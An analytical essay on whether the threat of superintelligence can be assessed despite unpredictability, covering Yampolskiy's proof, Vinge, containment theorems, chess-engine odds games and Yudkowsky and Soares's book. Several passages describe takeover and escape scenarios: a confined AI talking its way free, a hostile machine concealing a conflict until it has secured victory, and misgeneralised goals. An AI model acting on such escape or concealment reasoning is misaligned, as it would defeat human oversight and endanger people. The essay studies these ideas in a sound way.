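# Can the threat from a superintelligence be assessed if its behaviour cannot be predicted?

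## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be foreseen

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain of interest. This definition closely follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2014, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else falls far short of this standard. Nobody has built a superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a route to one in which AI systems of roughly human ability design more capable systems, which then design even better ones.

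Some people fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die, while existential risk also covers other outcomes that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Much of the fear is about misalignment, which means that an AI system has goals or tendencies its makers and users did not intend. Such a system can do harm without malice. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares humanity's position with that of ants on a building site. The builders do not hate the ants, but they bulldoze the colony because it is in the way of the houses they want to build. On a smaller scale, a passenger who tells a self-driving car only to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit, because the instruction left out most of what the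 passenger cared about.

A far more intelligent system might also be kinder. A tradition in ethics that goes back to Kant links greater rationality with better moral understanding. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the case for extinction risk has to assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence.

### The argument and a proof of it

Could anyone say in advance what a superintelligence would do? A short argument leads to the answer no:

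1. To predict reliably what an agent will do, a predictor needs ability comparable to the agent's own.
2. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in virtually every domain.
3. So people cannot reliably predict what a superintelligence would do.

The argument depends on its claim about predictors. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, supports that claim with the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The entry restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, which a child can learn to play perfectly, after which no amount of extra intelligence helps an opponent.

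In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turned the same idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

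The proof is valid only for the narrow claim that nobody can predict every specific action precisely and consistently. Predicting some actions is much easier. A patient can be sure that a surgeon will scrub before operating without knowing how to operate. Yampolskiy accepts this limit and says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. The inference that anyone who can predict a decision must be equally smart is also weaker than it looks, because a predictor may have means other than thinking. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's computations on paper and arrive at every move, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Engineers, however, can run a copy of a program and watch what it does, and the entry's claim covers only prediction without machine aid.

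Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out predicting what a particular program will do. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, calls it trivial to see that engineers can verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. A superintelligence would be far more complex, but then the obstacle is its complexity, not the theorem, and people have to find out case by case how much complexity makes prediction impossible.

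### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the idea famous with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge credited Good with identifying the essence of this runaway process but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to emerge between 2005 and 2030 from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called this event the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel its effect.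 They had once set their wildest futures millions of years ahead, but now saw "an opaque wall across the future" not far off.

Vinge thought that the world after the singularity, and the minds in it, could not be foreseen. He had only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, or even a day or two later, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He did not think speed alone was the reason. He distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs faster ("weak superhumanity") from a mind of a different quality ("strong superhumanity"), and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight. He believed that minds able to copy and merge parts of themselves would not fit the usual frame of good and evil.

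Yet the essay makes several forecasts. Vinge predicted that competition between countries and companies would defeat any ban. He called extinction one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He also predicted that attempts to confine a superintelligence would fail, comparing it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge was confident of the escape even though he did not know what the advice would be. Later writers coined the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while fairly sure of where they will lead.

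Vinge softened his claim further when questioned in an online discussion that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reported being mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge also ranked the possible futures by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very fast takeoff from finely distributed computing first, followed by no Singularity at all, because people would never master the complexity of software. Another participant, Finney (1998), responded to the comparison with ants by noting that ants manage to predict some of what humans do.

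### Actions, abilities, goals and results

Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish four things a person might try to predict about an agent: its actions, its abilities, its goals and the results it brings about. Yampolskiy's proof is only about actions, meaning the particular steps the agent takes.

The laws of physics limit what a superintelligence could do, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed starting by excluding futures that those laws forbid. But they still allow a wide range of abilities, and within that range experts have a poor record of predicting even today's systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay; ChatGPT came out a few months later. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems released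 in November 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. In both cases progress was faster than experts expected, which should worry anyone who plans to prepare safeguards only just before they are needed.

The disagreement about goals is sharper. In an early reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy also quotes, Bostrom argued that since people will create the first superintelligences, people can influence what those systems value, and that a forecaster who knew the creators' values could say a good deal about the world that followed. His argument works if creators can reliably give a system the goals they want. But *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, says that an AI system may form goals that are only very indirectly related to its training objective. If so, goals may be the hardest of the four to foresee.

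Results depend on both goals and abilities, so someone who knew both could predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. Some people think they can make predictions even without knowing the goals, because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Yampolskiy accepts a strong form of this thesis in the same paper that contains the impossibility proof. Bostrom went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Anyone who makes either claim accepts that something can be known about how a superintelligence would behave, though neither claim is a forecast of human extinction.

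### Three conclusions from one premise

People nevertheless draw conflicting conclusions about the danger from the premise that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members believe that nobody can predict precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, but still expect that it would almost certainly end human civilisation and probably all human life. They base this on two further beliefs, that nobody could correct the system's goals once it was running and that the available technology favours attack over defence. They use unpredictability only to argue that people could not prepare a defence against an attack they cannot imagine.

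The opposite conclusion is that the fear has no basis. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. On this view, if nobody can say what a superintelligence would do, there is nothing to test. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a milder position, agnosticism about the course of AI. But Andreessen's reasoning shows at most that nobody has established the danger. The claim that superintelligence will be harmless is just as hard to test, so his conclusion also requires putting the whole burden of proof on those who warn of danger. Andreessen also sees a contradiction in imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world but dull enough to follow a faulty instruction blindly. Torres answers that a superintelligence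 with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would be doing exactly what it was told, and doing it well, so its intelligence would not correct a bad goal.

The remaining conclusion is caution. Torres writes that superintelligence could turn out to be an over-hyped risk but might not, and that the stakes call for "thoughtful caution". This conclusion also needs an extra premise, that careful steps make a good outcome more likely than careless ones. Somebody who knew nothing about what a superintelligence would do could not know that either. Torres does not argue from ignorance alone, however, and agrees with Bostrom that doom is the default outcome unless people solve the control problem.

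### What it means to assess a threat

Assessing the threat from a superintelligence involves three questions: what the system would do, how likely a catastrophe is, and what people should do about it. It can be possible to answer one without answering the others, as house fires show. An insurer with good records can predict how many of ten thousand similar houses will burn this year, even though no owner can predict whether their own house will catch fire, in which room, or from what cause. Even with both kinds of knowledge, an owner couldn't decide whether to install sprinklers without also considering the price and who sleeps upstairs. An owner who has never seen the insurer's figures still has good reason to buy a cheap smoke alarm.

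There are no records of past superintelligences from which to estimate the threat, as there are of house fires. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave the standard account of what changes when such records are missing. Knight kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fires. A champagne maker, for example, cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for chances that people cannot measure. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only form an estimate, because the case is too unlike others for anyone to tabulate.

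Knight accepted that people in the manufacturer's position have an opinion about the odds, act on it, and can express it as a fraction. Today that fraction is called a subjective probability, a number that states how strongly someone believes something, however they arrived at it. He objected that it looks just like the insurer's figure but has far weaker support. He also admitted that the difference is one of degree. Nothing is entirely unique, so a forecaster can always find a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate the new one, by taking a loose enough view of what counts as similar. A superintelligence might be grouped with new technologies, most of which killed few people, or with the arrival of more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable. The estimate depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. Knight mentioned that one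 could instead look at how often the person making the estimate has been right before.

Knight's manufacturer can at least list what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI presents "radical uncertainty", a term it borrows from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. Policy analysts use the broader term "deep uncertainty" when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. People disagree about superintelligence in all three of the ways described in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND: over how the system works, which probabilities to use, and how to value the outcomes.

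RAND advises planners to test each policy against a wide range of plausible futures instead of predicting one future and then acting on it. It recommends choosing a policy that does tolerably in most of those futures over one that does best in the likeliest, and building in ways to adjust it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies this approach to AI and calls for regulators who can act early, scale up their measures and respond quickly as conditions change. This lets people decide what to do without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, though somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include. The approach also assumes that there will be time to learn and adjust. The people who most fear extinction deny this, because they hold that losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible.

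At the end of 2026 no AI system meets the definition of a superintelligence, and Vinge's window has four years left. But AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It also does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, which is the loop Good described in 1965. More than a billion people use AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies backed the call.

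## Chess engines: the moves cannot be predicted, the winner can

Chess programs have beaten the strongest human players for more than twenty years, so people have a long record of facing something far better than themselves, if only at one task. That record is a good test of Yampolskiy's claim to have proved that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

### Yampolskiy's proof, step by step

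In Yampolskiy's proof, anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions can also make them, and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence, which its definition rules out. The proof requires predicting every decision, because someone who foresees half of a chess engine's moves can copy only half of its play. So a person could correctly predict 999,999 of a superintelligence's next million decisions without contradicting the proof. The one they missed could be disastrous, but nothing in the proof makes that likely.

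The second step has a gap as well. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs some versions of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) on computers at home, explains in the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that he also updates its opening book, a stored list of replies for the first moves of a game. He can look up what Leela will play in those moves without being nearly as good at chess. Making the same decisions shows equal ability only if the person works them out unaided, in new situations and in the time available. Adding those conditions would make Yampolskiy's proof sound, but the proof would then come close to repeating the definition of a superintelligence.

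The proof is about predicting a decision, but people often need only the easier skill of recognising a good decision once they see it. A club player who would never find a queen sacrifice can follow it when someone shows the checkmate at the end. If people could always check plans this way, they could let a superintelligence propose plans and carry out only those they had checked. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an example where checking fails. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a scheme to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. Chess players know the rules, so they have every fact they need to check a line of play, given enough time, but people checking a superintelligence's plans for the world might lack some of the facts they need.

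We can also know something about all of an agent's decisions without being able to predict any of them. Nobody can say which move Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, will choose in a difficult position, but the move will be legal because the software that runs the game accepts no other. Similarly, a system would be safe if every decision open to it were harmless, even if its choice among them were surprising. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" therefore doesn't follow. It is much harder to say whether engineers could ever build such a limit around a system that acts in the world. Yampolskiy still thinks that people can aim for safer AI, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

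### A theorem about all programs

Other researchers have tried to derive an impossibility result from computer science instead of from the meaning of "smarter". In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that there can be no perfect harm checker, a program that reads any other program and its input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether running it would harm people.

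The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will eventually stop. Given any program, we can write a second one that runs the first and then, if that run ends, does something that harms people. The second program causes harm exactly if the first one stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program stops by checking the second program for harm. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

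This is a worst-case result, with the same limit as Rice's theorem. Any checker engineers might write will give a wrong answer, or none, for some program. The result does not show how common such programs are, or whether they include any system that somebody would actually build. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, made this objection within weeks in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. People also build reliable calculators, even though, as the philosophical essayists Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, the same reasoning would show that nobody can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator.

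Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. CSER replies that engineers could design a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, and nobody thinks that this makes people unpredictable in principle. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a highly developed intelligence to be able to run any program, as language models in principle already can, and they put the burden of proof on whoever says that a system is safe, which seems fair. Still, a system's ability to run the contrived program in the proof doesn't make it likely to do so.

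The theorem also leaves engineers free to refuse every program that they cannot show to be harmless. They would reject some harmless programs, but they would never accept a harmful one. Engineers already verify train-scheduling software by restricting what the programs may do. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that any such restriction could work for a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty, because its input would be the whole state of the world. They may well be right, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to verify against either, but this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem does not support. The researchers concede that in practice people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. The Max Planck Society, which employed two of them, left this qualification out of the title of its press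 release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own argument is about particular systems, so it avoids the worst-case problem. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If there were a simple method for predicting whether a particular superintelligence would do harm, the superintelligence could apply it to itself and learn the result of its deliberation early, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that there is no such method. In one of their illustrations, a person is deciding between pasta and ratatouille for dinner. That person can't be sure in advance which they will choose, but can be entirely sure that they won't poison the other guests. Similarly, a safety prediction has to exclude certain results, and an agent may be able to exclude them without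 knowing which of the others it will reach.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A person can predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, could not have said where it would move, but they knew that it would try to win. Later writers called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

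In a thought experiment from Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a spectator who has no idea which of twenty legal moves Deep Blue will choose can give each a probability of 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. On every turn, the spectator gives the same probabilities to both machines' moves. Yet anyone playing against them would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

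A move that looks poor should also shift the spectator's forecast in opposite directions, depending on which program plays it. If Deep Blue plays it, the program has probably found something the spectator overlooked, and its opponent should expect to do worse than before. RandomBlue has just picked a bad move at random, so its opponent can relax. The spectator can think a move looks poor and still expect it to help Deep Blue only because nobody can follow all the possible continuations to the end. Anyone who could would work out the result directly and wouldn't need a separate opinion about it.

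In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the chess engine Stockfish 17 as an example. They couldn't predict its moves in a match against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. They argue that as AI systems that act in the world get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will achieve the outcomes they are steering toward.

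Predicting the winner requires some reason to believe in its skill, though. Deep Blue's programmers had written the search that chose its moves, and people who know nothing about programming can judge Stockfish by the many games it has won. At first, a superintelligence would have no such record. It would by definition be more able than people, but the definition doesn't specify by how much, or whether the difference is enough to win. In chess, ratings measure the difference in skill, and a formula converts it into an expected score.

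### What a rating gap is worth

The number is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Players gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse. The expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For two equal players the gap is 0, the power of ten is 1, and each can expect half a point per game. A player 400 points stronger can expect 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. At 800 points the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. So a lead of 800 points makes the result of a single game close to certain, but it does not help in guessing a move.

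For very large rating gaps, the formula gives odds that nobody has checked. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and gives Stockfish 14's as 3549. Under the formula, that gap of 2449 points gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning. The blogger calls such estimates crude and thinks the real chance is lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

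Subtracting a human rating from an engine's is also a problem. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, the manual of a commercial chess program, warns that engine ratings come purely from games between computers. Since the rating formula uses only differences, adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged. To put people and engines on the same scale, they would have to play each other often on equal terms, which they seldom do because the games are so one-sided. Even lists of engines may not share a scale. In De Billoëz's forum thread *Real engine ELO*, John Kominek describes two well-known lists as unconnected pools of players, each accurate only within itself. Magnus Carlsen's rating of 2853 is 696 points below Stockfish 14's, which would imply that Carlsen could expect about two points from a hundred games, but this gap is not a measured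 one. The engine is clearly stronger, but the size of the difference is partly guesswork.

### Starting without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players have long made uneven games interesting by giving odds, which means the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. People and engines have played a great many games at odds in the past three years, and these games show how far skill can make up for a lack of resources.

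Engines were not always good at playing a knight down. Komodo Dragon played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, and won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela's developers then trained versions of their engine on games that it began a knight down against a program that imitates strong human play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that one of these versions won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The following spring, Leela played a series of fast online games without one of its knights against Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, and won by 14 points to 2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025).

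Most of these games had short time limits, which favour the machine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money. Leela started without a rook in 31 of the games, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Under Elo's formula, that score of 22 points out of 31 corresponds to a 155-point rating advantage, so Leela without a rook played like a 2321-rated human with both rooks. The humans who won had to play almost perfectly. They all scored at least 97% on a scale that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, while some people who scored 90 to 92% lost.

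| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% of 18 games |
| a knight | Nakamura, world no. 2 | blitz | 88% of 16 games |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
| a rook | Jerusalem players, rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
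| its queen (the opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 41% of 34 games |

Xiong's games come from a challenge in March 2026. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Several grandmasters and many international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried. Xiong was the only one to finish ahead at the slower of the two speeds, and needed more than one day. Leela Chess Zero reports that beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average. Leela often blocked the position until its opponent could see no way to make progress without giving material back.

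When Leela played without a rook and each player had three minutes, its results corresponded to a rating of 2909. With ninety minutes each, the rating fell to 2321, nearly 600 points lower, because people had longer to think. Much of Leela's advantage in these games therefore came from speed, and no rule fixes how long people would have to think in a conflict with a superintelligence.

The other is how wrong people had been about the winner. For decades, according to Leela Chess Zero, it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine. titotal's experiment led to a similar mistake. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it played without a rook, Stockfish won about twenty games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed some thirty more games to get a win. titotal concluded that a large enough lead in resources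 beats any amount of intelligence. But Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, which works poorly when it can win only through the opponent's mistakes. Leela's developers trained it for that situation, and in fast games a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even with it when it starts without a queen. titotal is some 1300 points below that. Both engines played without a queen, and nobody could have predicted the difference in their results from Stockfish's enormous rating. Even in chess, then, the winner is easy to predict only when the sides start equal or when people have already tried the handicap.

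titotal's general conclusion survives, since some handicaps really are too much. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results for many of them, drew a comment from somebody who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess in their life. This person beat Leela when it started without both bishops and both knights, after about nine attempts. Once few pieces were left, Leela had few possible moves, and a beginner could check each of them for danger. Skill needs something to work with. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also gives a reason to think that online results flatter the engine, which is that people who start winning regularly tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying.

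### The physical world is not a chessboard

The chess comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity only if the world is like chess in the ways that make the winner predictable. In a normal game of chess, both sides start equal, everyone knows each side's goal, and the rules are fixed, so nobody can invent a new piece halfway through.

People and a new superintelligence would not start equal. titotal expects people to have by far the bigger army, as well as the power stations and computers that the machine runs on, and says that a missile heading for its servers would be hard to defeat by intelligence alone. A reader replied that a hostile machine would hide the conflict until it had secured victory, rather than announce itself when it was weakest. If that is right, the machine would choose when the conflict starts, and the size of people's lead today matters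 less than how much of it they would have left by then. titotal accepts much of this, and lists secrecy, new technology and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent side outside chess.

It also helps the more intelligent side when the rules leave the possible moves open. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the game. But Arbital describes a hypothetical perfect player that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Every game takes place inside a much larger world, where people cannot list all the possible moves.

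In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that a superintelligence is possible, but disputes that it would then be bound to find a way to kill everyone. A chess player can be sure of losing to a better player without knowing how. Kaveh argues that this kind of prediction mostly fails in the physical world, where the outcome depends on how the attack would be carried out, because somebody has to haul the material, build the factories and coordinate the attack across the globe without anyone noticing the preparations. Kaveh suspects that people who write about extinction, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, take hacking a computer as their model and forget how slowly everything else moves.

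This is a good objection to treating victory as automatic. A chess move takes no time to carry out and never fails, so a better plan always gives a better result, which isn't true outside chess. Leela's games partly support Kaveh, because a side with too few pieces loses however well it plays. They also count against relying on friction without measuring it, because chess experts were confident about the rook and were wrong. Friction mostly causes delay, which supports Kaveh's claim about the years before 2030 much more than the "probably ever" in the title. If hauling the material takes thirty years, the danger comes thirty years later, unless people use the time to do something about it.

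### Chaos and its limits

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so every detailed forecast eventually becomes worthless, however intelligent the forecaster. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this to superintelligence. Weather simulations get better every decade, but beyond about ten days they are still worse than a guess from local historical averages.

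Pinball is a cleaner example. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom, around a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to over two centimetres, about the size of a disk. Better instruments hardly help, because measuring the ball's position five times more precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce, and quantum physics limits how precise a measurement can be.

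Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably also makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long time. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole behaves chaotically. They also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even though its course is not, and a manipulator who talks to a million people may need only the statistics.

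*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that chaos can't prevent planning in general, since people carry out long and complicated plans in the same chaotic world. To argue that chaos offers any protection, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is, which would also rule out most future human progress. A planner can also often avoid a chaotic system or control it. The paper's example is the double pendulum, which swings chaotically but can be forced to stand upright by rapid vibration. Pinball players similarly use the flippers to correct the ball's course whenever it comes back, without calculating twelve bounces ahead.

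The disagreement depends on how much better than people anything could be. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, argues that people would be at a serious disadvantage against a superintelligence if they are far below the best possible performance at many skills, but not if they are already close to it. Even the best possible weather forecast for a month ahead would not be very accurate, but nobody knows what the best possible performance is in persuasion, engineering or military strategy. In chess, which people had studied for centuries, Leela's developers keep finding that an engine can surpass the best human play by more than they had imagined when they began.

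### Winning is a known goal

The remaining difference between chess and the world, and the one that matters most for extinction, is that Yudkowsky and Soares know what Stockfish is trying to do when they predict that it will win. The rules define winning, and programmers built the engine to pursue it. With a superintelligence, the same reasoning predicts only that it would reach its goal, and whether that means a cure for cancer or the death of everyone depends on what the goal is.

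Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore call it a fallacy to think that knowledge of goals can replace prediction. They consider how someone might learn an AI system's goals. If a goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, then one has to know the behaviour first, and the explanation is circular. Writing the goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but nobody builds advanced AI that way. Developers train a system until it performs well, and training doesn't reveal which goals it has learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. Everyone assumes it has learned to solve mazes. Then somebody gives it red paint, and it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to prefer red ground.

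Their argument is strongest against people who claim to know that a system's goals are good. It is weaker against the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some things follow from almost any goal. Arbital suggests that people who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was moving power around efficiently without knowing what the power was for. They would still not know whether the machine was dangerous to them.

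An observer can easily misread a goal even in chess. When Leela is far behind, it often repeats moves and allows an early draw, even against weaker players it would probably have gone on to beat. Someone who had seen only those games might think it was playing for a draw. Leela allows these draws because it is set to assume that every opponent is strong enough to score 50% against it at the given odds, and on that assumption a draw from a bad position is a good result. Its developers can explain this because they chose the setting. With a system whose goals came out of training, they would have to infer those goals from its games alone.

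## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: predicting the end but not the route

Yudkowsky and Soares can predict that Stockfish will beat them at chess because they know it is playing to win. They think nobody can know in advance what a superintelligence would want, but they make a much bolder prediction about it. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president.

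Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence. They don't claim to know whether or when that will happen, and they call for a treaty to stop anyone from building one. They compare their warning to the fear of nuclear war, and write that the people who thought such a war would destroy everything were right about the danger but underestimated humanity's ability to hold back.

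### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls". The date of an invention and the headlines about AI two years from now are hard calls. It is easier to predict that somebody will eventually do something if the laws of physics allow it. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes two of their examples. You will almost certainly not win tomorrow's lottery, even though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

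So we can consistently claim to know the end but not the route. But in both examples we have a separate reason to be sure of the end. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, only one of the 13,983,816 possible combinations wins the jackpot. The ice melts because the water is hot. In a freezer it would stay frozen, even though its molecules would be just as hard to follow. We can't infer the end from our ignorance of the route without some other reason to think that nearly all routes lead there.

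Quirk also searched the book for every "easy call". One is that someone in 1975 could have known that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and another is that someone in 2006 could have known that a superintelligence would be able to predict how some carefully chosen proteins fold. According to the reviewer in *Book Review*, many people called the protein claim crazy when Yudkowsky made it. The AI company DeepMind then solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence. The protein prediction was a real success, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose these examples themselves, mostly after the fact, so the examples can't show how often easy calls fail. They do mention one failure. In 1972 it would have been an easy call that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up about ten kilometres above the ground, but she survived.

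Their case that extinction is an easy call has five steps:

1. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
3. Humans would be in the way, or would consist of matter the system could use for something else.
4. The more capable side wins.
5. People may get no second try.

### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers create a language model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. For each weight, a computer works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have made the correct output more probable. It then adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this until the model performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a system as "grown, not crafted", because the method works even if nobody understands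 what goes on inside the model.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to differ from the ones its makers intended, and their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving descendants, but it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a taste for sweet and fatty food helped people eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. An AI system might similarly have a preference that happens to make it helpful in the situations it meets now. With more options, it would satisfy that preference in other ways.

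This prediction about goals excludes some without specifying which ones the system will have. Such predictions can be sound. Someone who throws a dart blindfolded will almost certainly miss a pinhead, even though nobody can predict where the dart will land. But that confidence depends heavily on how large the target is and how well the thrower can aim.

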